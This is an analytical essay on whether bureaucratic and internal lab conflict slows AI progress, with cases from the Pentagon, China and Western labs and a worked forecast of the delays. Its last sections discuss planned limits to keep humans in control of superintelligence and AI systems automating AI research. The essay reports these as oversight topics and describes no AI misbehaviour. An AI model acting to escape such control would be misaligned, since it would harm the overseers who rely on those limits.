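Andrew Imbrie, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019) that the military would find adopting AI harder than inventing it. AI raises the status of some jobs and lowers the status of others, so the people who stand to lose will resist. A system that manages a battle by itself threatens far more careers than one that analyzes surveillance video. Imbrie's example, taken from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, was the X-47B, an experimental drone that the US Navy decided not to turn into a regular program. The Defense Department also took more than seven years on average to turn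 a concept into a first usable system.

Imbrie expected this kind of politics to matter less when the use of force is at stake and in a crisis, when officials defer to the president. He expected it to matter more when agencies are working out a policy's details or carrying it out, when career staff make the decisions, and when the government is dividing scarce resources.

The 2026 dispute fits this only partly. Officials treated Mythos as an emergency, yet they fought harder, and most of those named in the reports were political appointees. But the president settled the question of the order himself, and Commerce regained influence afterwards through a power it already had. This suggests that agencies have more freedom in carrying out a policy than in choosing it, as Imbrie predicted.

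The Pentagon has reorganized its AI offices several times. It created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to help the services adopt AI. In 2022 it merged the center with its data and software teams under a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it placed that office under the undersecretary for research and engineering, one level lower. Each change brought new bosses and probably led to some loss of staff and time.

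It is hard to attribute any program's delay to these changes. The Pentagon set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023 and replaced it with a unit for rapid adoption in December 2024. It spent those 16 months mostly studying the technology, but the task force had good reasons for caution, because chatbots make things up and the military handles secrets. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025, before that summer's reorganization, so the reorganization can't have delayed them. It launched a chatbot service for its whole workforce in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, but big banks and hospitals were slow too.

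Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze drone video, shows that adoption does not always stall. A small team with a senior sponsor in the department began work in April 2017 and had software in the field by December. Maven survived a 2022 reorganization that moved most of it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and it became a regular program in 2023. This fits Imbrie's distinction, since the software took over tedious work that few officers wanted to keep.

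More recent disputes have been less orderly. The Pentagon's approach to AI is driven "more by whim and influence" than by clear principles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic put one of the strongest model families off limits to much of the military while Bessent and Wiles were working to reopen talks with the company, so one part of the government was pushing away a supplier that another part thought it needed. Meanwhile, the president asked for faster adoption in the June 2 order and in a national security memorandum four days later, as Klare (2026) noted in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

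Conflict within agencies can delay a military's adoption of AI, and that delay can lose a war, but it does little to slow frontier development. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million per company. Even if the Pentagon spent that much in a single year, it would be about half a percent of OpenAI's annual sales.

### Ministries, provinces and companies in China

Imbrie argued that China's central government can't avoid such quarrels by giving orders, because dozens of ministries and many state-owned companies each have their own interests and budgets. Officials keep data to themselves, creating "information islands" that Chinese leaders have long complained about, and some hide bad news from their superiors. State-owned arms makers exchange little technology with commercial firms, and Xi Jinping set up a high-level commission to force them to cooperate. Imbrie also cited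 the Strategic Support Force, which Xi created to handle space and cyber operations, as a sign of commitment to reform. Xi dissolved it in 2024 and split its work among separate forces, so China's military has also had trouble settling on a structure.

Competition among local governments is easier to see because it produces data centers. After the property market slumped, officials in many provinces wanted data centers as a new source of growth, and a quick project could help their careers. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. Chinese media said that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Some data centers were too far from customers, and others had the wrong mix of chips for customers' work. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many centers were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity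 and that Beijing was planning a national network to sell the surplus. The same month, Xi publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

Under the test, an idle chip counts as lost work, so this rivalry was wasteful. But it probably set China's leading labs back less than one would expect from the share of chips left unused. It is hard to train one large model on scattered chips of different makes, and the labs mainly lacked Nvidia's best chips, which American export controls kept from them. A central planner would have wasted less money but faced the same controls.

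Local rivalry can also help the labs, since a startup benefits when several cities compete for it. Cities including Shanghai and Beijing have given startups vouchers for computing time, and in late 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips. It is unclear how much this sped up model training, because the vouchers were small compared with the budgets of companies such as Alibaba.

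In China, the best candidate for an unplanned brake is a conflict between officials and DeepSeek over chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after its R1 model succeeded that January. Training on Huawei's chips kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training. One person said this was the main reason its next model had missed a planned launch in May.

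If the account is right, officials delayed DeepSeek by at least three months. They chose the chips but did not intend the delay, so the case passes the step of the test that rules out deliberate slowdowns. The cause was partly technical, though, and the newspaper also reported that preparing the data had taken longer than expected. The delay did little to slow the field, since another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a strong open model, Kimi K2, that July, and the American labs were ahead of both.

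The evidence from China is mixed. Provinces wasted money on data centers, but competition among companies probably sped up the development of Chinese models. When a ministry and a company disagreed, the company lost time and a rival made up for the delay. Most of this evidence comes from foreign newspapers and anonymous sources, who would rarely learn of an argument between two ministries.

### One Western project?

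Some people want the United States to stop relying on competing companies to develop AI. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Such a project would move disputes between companies inside a single organization.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note its authors call rough, considers how merging Western projects would affect the speed of AGI development. Pooling all Western compute would speed up the work, while more bureaucracy and the loss of innovation from having fewer projects would slow it down. China might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. The authors don't know which effects would be larger.

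The formula for lost chips gives a rough size for the gain if we run it in reverse. Suppose three equal labs merge and compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The merged project has three times as much compute as each lab had, which a single lab would have needed

ln(3) / ln(2.5) = 1.2 years

of growth to reach. With two equal labs the gain is about nine months. These figures are probably too high, since the labs already copy one another, and some of the chips would still have to serve customers.

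The project could waste up to two-thirds of its compute and still have as much left as one of the three labs. Slower growth would be more damaging in the long run. If the project's compute doubled every year, while the separate labs' compute would have grown 2.5-fold a year, the project's advantage would disappear after about five years. If the project's compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would disappear after just over two. Congress would have to approve much of the money every year, and private investors have lately been willing to pay for very fast growth.

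A reader of the note objected that pooled compute might not speed up progress at all, because progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failed training run. Competing companies will differ in how well they make these decisions, and the reader argued that the best of them will probably be better run than a single project. The reader added that the Manhattan Project filled a gap that doesn't exist in AI, where companies already have strong reasons to build the technology and investors who will pay for it. The authors replied that they had allowed for bureaucracy and reduced innovation. They tentatively agreed that a merger might slow progress, but said they could change their minds if the single project had much more compute.

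The disagreement therefore depends partly on how unequal the labs are. If one well-run lab already had most of the compute, a merger would add little to it and might ruin its management. If compute were spread evenly among five labs, the merged project could outperform the separate labs even if it were fairly badly run. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind offers a little evidence for pooling, but those labs already had the same owner, and the merged lab still fell behind in 2026.

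Under a single project, internal conflict could also delay the field for longer. At the moment, a feud at the leading lab can delay the field only until a close rival catches up. With one Western project, the nearest rival would probably be a Chinese lab several months behind, so a feud could delay the field by several months. Staff would have fewer places to go, too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take over so much compute that large training runs elsewhere became impossible. Researchers who lost an argument could then resign, but they couldn't start another Anthropic, and like most nuclear scientists they would have little leverage over their bosses.

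Officials would probably fight over the project too. Forethought points out that there is only one president, with limited attention. The president could end any dispute inside the project but couldn't follow most of them. In 2026 the same government struggled to keep a director at a $10 million testing center, which isn't encouraging, but that is weak evidence about a project with the highest priority and a boss like General Groves.

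Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize but describes how to make a centralized project safer. A board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters could have a representative argue their case anonymously. Because these measures would add veto points on purpose, a pause under them would be a planned brake, though a board that constantly disagreed with the project's director could easily become an unplanned one.

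Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance, mainly because it would put too much power in one place and not because of its speed. Forethought adds that a larger American lead could make the race less dangerous, since the leader would have room to slow down near the end. But it doubts this would work out, because China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the models. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that rivals would sabotage an American AGI project rather than let it win. If they are right, the project's biggest delays might come from abroad, even if its own teams got along well.

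## Allowing for internal conflict in a forecast

In most years, the feuds at OpenAI, Google and Meta justify pushing back a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do most AI research by themselves by almost nothing, even if the feuds do slow the work.

### Friction already in the trend

Most AI forecasts extrapolate from past results, which labs produced while dealing with internal conflict. For example, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, and Google split its researchers between two groups. The trend already includes any delay these events caused, so a forecaster who extends it and then adds two months for infighting counts the same delay twice.

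Suppose internal conflict has delayed the field by ten days in a typical year. The trend line then rises 355/365, or about 97%, as fast as it would have without conflict, and extending it by a year already includes another ten days of delay. If the forecaster expects conflict to cause 25 days of delay next year, the right adjustment is the additional 15 days.

Whether to add an allowance for internal conflict depends partly on which years the trend line covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The reasoning line starts in late 2024, so it reflects Meta's upheaval but not the week in 2023 when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. A forecaster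 who uses that line and thinks another such week is likely has a case for adding an allowance. Epoch AI chose among the curves by hiding the later results and checking how well each curve predicted them. That is a good test of a forecast, but it can't separate the effect of internal friction from everything else that shapes the slope.

Some forecasts start from planned data centers and chip orders. Those plans leave out internal conflict, so forecasters should add the full delay they expect conflict to cause. The plans also leave out late power connections and failed training runs, which probably deserve a bigger allowance.

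News coverage is a poor guide to whether internal conflict has become more disruptive. Reporters write more about AI companies than they did in 2023, so the number of reported feuds would have grown even if feuds were no more common. Idle chips or training runs that started late would be better evidence.

### Faster progress in a quarrelsome year

Internal conflict does not seem to have been a strong brake on AI progress in 2026. That year OpenAI lost a string of executives and fired three safety researchers, researchers resigned in public, and Google repeatedly missed deadlines. But *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November, reported OpenAI's pretraining loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and the loss had been falling much faster than before.

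*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate this loss. If the model is given the words "I really like" and the next word in the text is "chocolate", its loss on that word is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The overall loss is the average of these values over a test text, in this case taken from OpenAI's own code, and a lower loss is better.

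*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports METR's fit of two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that an OpenAI model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

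Any slowdown from infighting at OpenAI was weaker than whatever was speeding it up. Infighting may still have slowed the company somewhat, since nobody knows how fast the loss would have fallen without it. At the new rate, a month lost to infighting would leave the loss 0.013 higher than otherwise. The uncertainty about the rate is far larger, because if the old rate was 0.022 a year and the new one is four to ten times that, the new rate is anywhere from 0.09 to 0.22 a year.

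The pretraining loss curve can also fail to show a slowdown that certainly happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for weeks. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the curve would look the same with or without the delay.

The acceleration has a good explanation that has little to do with office politics in 2026. The pseudonymous gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then caught up by applying two years of saved-up research with far more chips than its last successful run had used. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and Mark Chen's admission that the company had let its pretraining skills weaken.

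OpenAI's pretraining loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling, so the obstacle wasn't one that every lab faced. Internal conflict could be part of the explanation, since OpenAI lost Sutskever, McGrew and Murati in 2024. But OpenAI's models still improved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that gain is about a year and a half of progress, much of it from reinforcement learning. OpenAI seems to have moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the departures may have made the neglect of pretraining worse.

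Broader measures sped up less. Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in trend in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that this skill improves benchmark scores but not pretraining loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested its models on a small amount of text.

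METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speedup.

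The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be a delayed gain from reasoning models. This makes a brake harder to detect in the aggregate record, because a lab can speed up for reasons of its own, and the field's trend follows whichever lab is in front.

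### A worked forecast

The inputs below are guesses, though the documented cases limit how far they can sensibly go.

- **Chance of a serious conflict: 20% a year.** "Serious" means that it stops or badly disrupts capability work at the leading lab. The OpenAI crisis of 2023 came closest, and it was a near miss, in about three years.
- **Lab delay: 13 weeks.** This is roughly the most that Meta's upheaval could have cost, and a little more than nothing can be shown for any leading lab.
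- **Runner-up's lag: 7 weeks.** Claude Fable 5 took about that long to overtake GPT-5.5 Pro.

The field loses the smaller of the lab delay and the lag, which here is 7 weeks. Multiplying by the 20% chance gives

0.2 × 7 = 1.4 weeks, or about ten days a year.

The table changes one input at a time, except in the last two rows, which change all three. The range for the lag comes from Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. OpenAI took the record back from Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days in late 2025, but then no other lab beat GPT-5.2 Pro for 18 weeks.

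| Case | Chance | Lab delay (weeks) | Lag (weeks) | Field delay if it happens (weeks) | Expected field delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 20% | 13 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Conflict is rare | 5% | 13 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Conflict is common | 50% | 13 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| Short disruption | 20% | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Long disruption | 20% | 26 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Close rival | 20% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Distant rival | 20% | 13 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
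| Everything low | 5% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Everything high | 50% | 26 | 18 | 18 | 63 |

Doubling the length of the conflict doesn't change the delay in the base case, because the rival has already taken the lead. The chance of conflict and the rival's lag matter more, and so does copying. If the rival loses half a week for every week the leader loses, the field delay in the base case rises from 7 weeks to the full 13, and the expected delay rises from 10 days to 18.

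Using an average conflict length slightly overstates the expected delay. Suppose half of all serious conflicts last 4 weeks and half last 22, which still averages 13. The short ones delay the field by 4 weeks and the long ones by 7, so the average delay is 5.5 weeks per conflict and the expected delay is 8 days a year.

None of these figures should be used directly in a forecast that extends a trend. If conflict was about as common in the years the trend is based on, the trend already includes the ten days, so the adjustment is zero. If the official thinks the chance has since doubled to 40%, the adjustment is ten days.

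News of a quarrel should noticeably change a forecast only when the quarrel has already stopped training at the leading lab. The chance of a stoppage is then 100%, so the forecast for the lab's next capability should move later by seven weeks minus the ten days already included in the trend, or about five and a half weeks.

Even so, other uncertainties are larger. METR's range for Anthropic runs from 1.3 to three times the old pace. A year's worth of progress would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four at the high end. This five-month difference is more than twice the figure in the most pessimistic row of the table.

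### What could change the brake's strength

The brake should weaken as AI systems do more of the research, because a lab would then depend less on people who might leave or refuse to work. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a post listed among METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher can do.

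If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, then AI accounts for more than a quarter of current progress. By a rough calculation, a four-week walkout by every researcher would then set the company back less than three weeks, if the AI systems worked just as well without them.

Models probably can't yet replace the people who decide which experiments are worth running. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newer tests, which include tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). While people choose experiments better than models do, the few who choose best can still delay a lab's work. Forecasts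 of when this will change vary from Benjamin Todd's, which extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, to a simple model that Kwa described in February 2026, which put nearly full automation around 2032.

Automation might also make internal conflict a stronger brake by widening the leader's lead. If the leader's research went twice as fast and the runner-up's didn't speed up, within a year the leader would be a year ahead, and a 13-week internal feud would delay the field by the full 13 weeks. So far, though, the speed-ups have spread between labs. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic got the same doubling as OpenAI about a year later and used it to catch up.

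Founders with firm voting control, as at Anthropic, can end most disputes quickly, but a dispute among the founders may last a long time. Suppose this halves the chance of a serious conflict to 10% and doubles its length to 26 weeks. The lab's expected delay stays at 2.6 weeks a year, but the field's falls from ten days to five. Rare, long conflicts slow the field less than frequent, short ones that delay the lab by the same amount on average.

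The number of labs near the front affects the forecast through the lag. Google's return to first place in October 2026 gave the field a third contender, which makes a long lag less likely. A single Western project would move the forecast to the "distant rival" row.

Very large training runs give more power to anyone who can hold one up. Outside estimates put the biggest runs at three or four months, according to gw. If a lab splits its chips evenly among ten projects, a dispute that blocks one of them stops a tenth of its work, but if it is about to put nearly all its chips into a single run, a dispute can stop almost everything until it ends. The lab also has a strong reason to end the dispute quickly, since idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones.

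### Should anyone rely on it?

An unplanned brake has some advantages. It needs no treaty or other agreement among rivals, and it can work even when a lab's leaders want to go as fast as possible. Public quarrels also bring out information that a united company would have kept to itself. Someone who believes that any delay is good, and that nobody will agree on a deliberate one, would prefer a delay of ten days a year to none.

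But nobody can schedule the ten days for when they would be useful. In the base case, four years out of five have no serious conflict, and in the fifth it might come while the lab is working on something harmless. People are also unlikely to use the time well. During OpenAI's five-day crisis in 2023, the staff were busy with who would run the company, and there is no sign that they made any model safer.

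Conflict may also slow safety work before it slows anything else, as the Superalignment team's shortage of chips and the October firings suggest. A quarrel that ends in a purge, as the one on OpenAI's board did in 2023, removes the people most likely to object next time. Forecasters should therefore expect internal conflict to slow development less after a serious fight, unless the objectors win.

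Planned limits are meant to solve these problems. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. Pachocki had already proposed pretraining loss as one measure for such limits.

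The same day, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen on its own to delay pretraining its next model from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks and was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it built four frontier models a year and each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, it would lose eight weeks a year. That is an upper limit, because other work would continue, but it is about three times the 2.6 weeks a year that the base case allows for conflict. Deliberate delays like these are also mostly too recent to be in a trend fitted to earlier years, so a forecaster looking for something to add should probably start with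 them.

A limit that all the leading labs kept would also avoid the problem of the runner-up. If they stopped together for 13 weeks and the best open models were about four months behind, the field would lose the whole 13 weeks. In the base case, unplanned delay takes about nine years to add up to that much, so an 11% chance of such a pause adds as much expected delay as a year of ordinary internal conflict.

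Whether labs would keep to a limit is less certain. Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to hold back unilaterally, and a lab can satisfy a limit on loss while getting more out of reinforcement learning. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's reply, adds that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Labs also test on different text and split it into fragments differently, so their loss figures aren't directly comparable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six AI companies signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.

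Internal conflict might make planned limits work better. Frontier labs currently keep training by default, so a disagreement among executives usually doesn't stop it. If a lab needed the consent of its chief scientist, head of safety and board to cross a limit, it would stop at the limit by default, and the same disagreement would keep it from going further. This depends on the people with a veto being hard to replace, since a founder who can dismiss all three could still cross the limit quickly.
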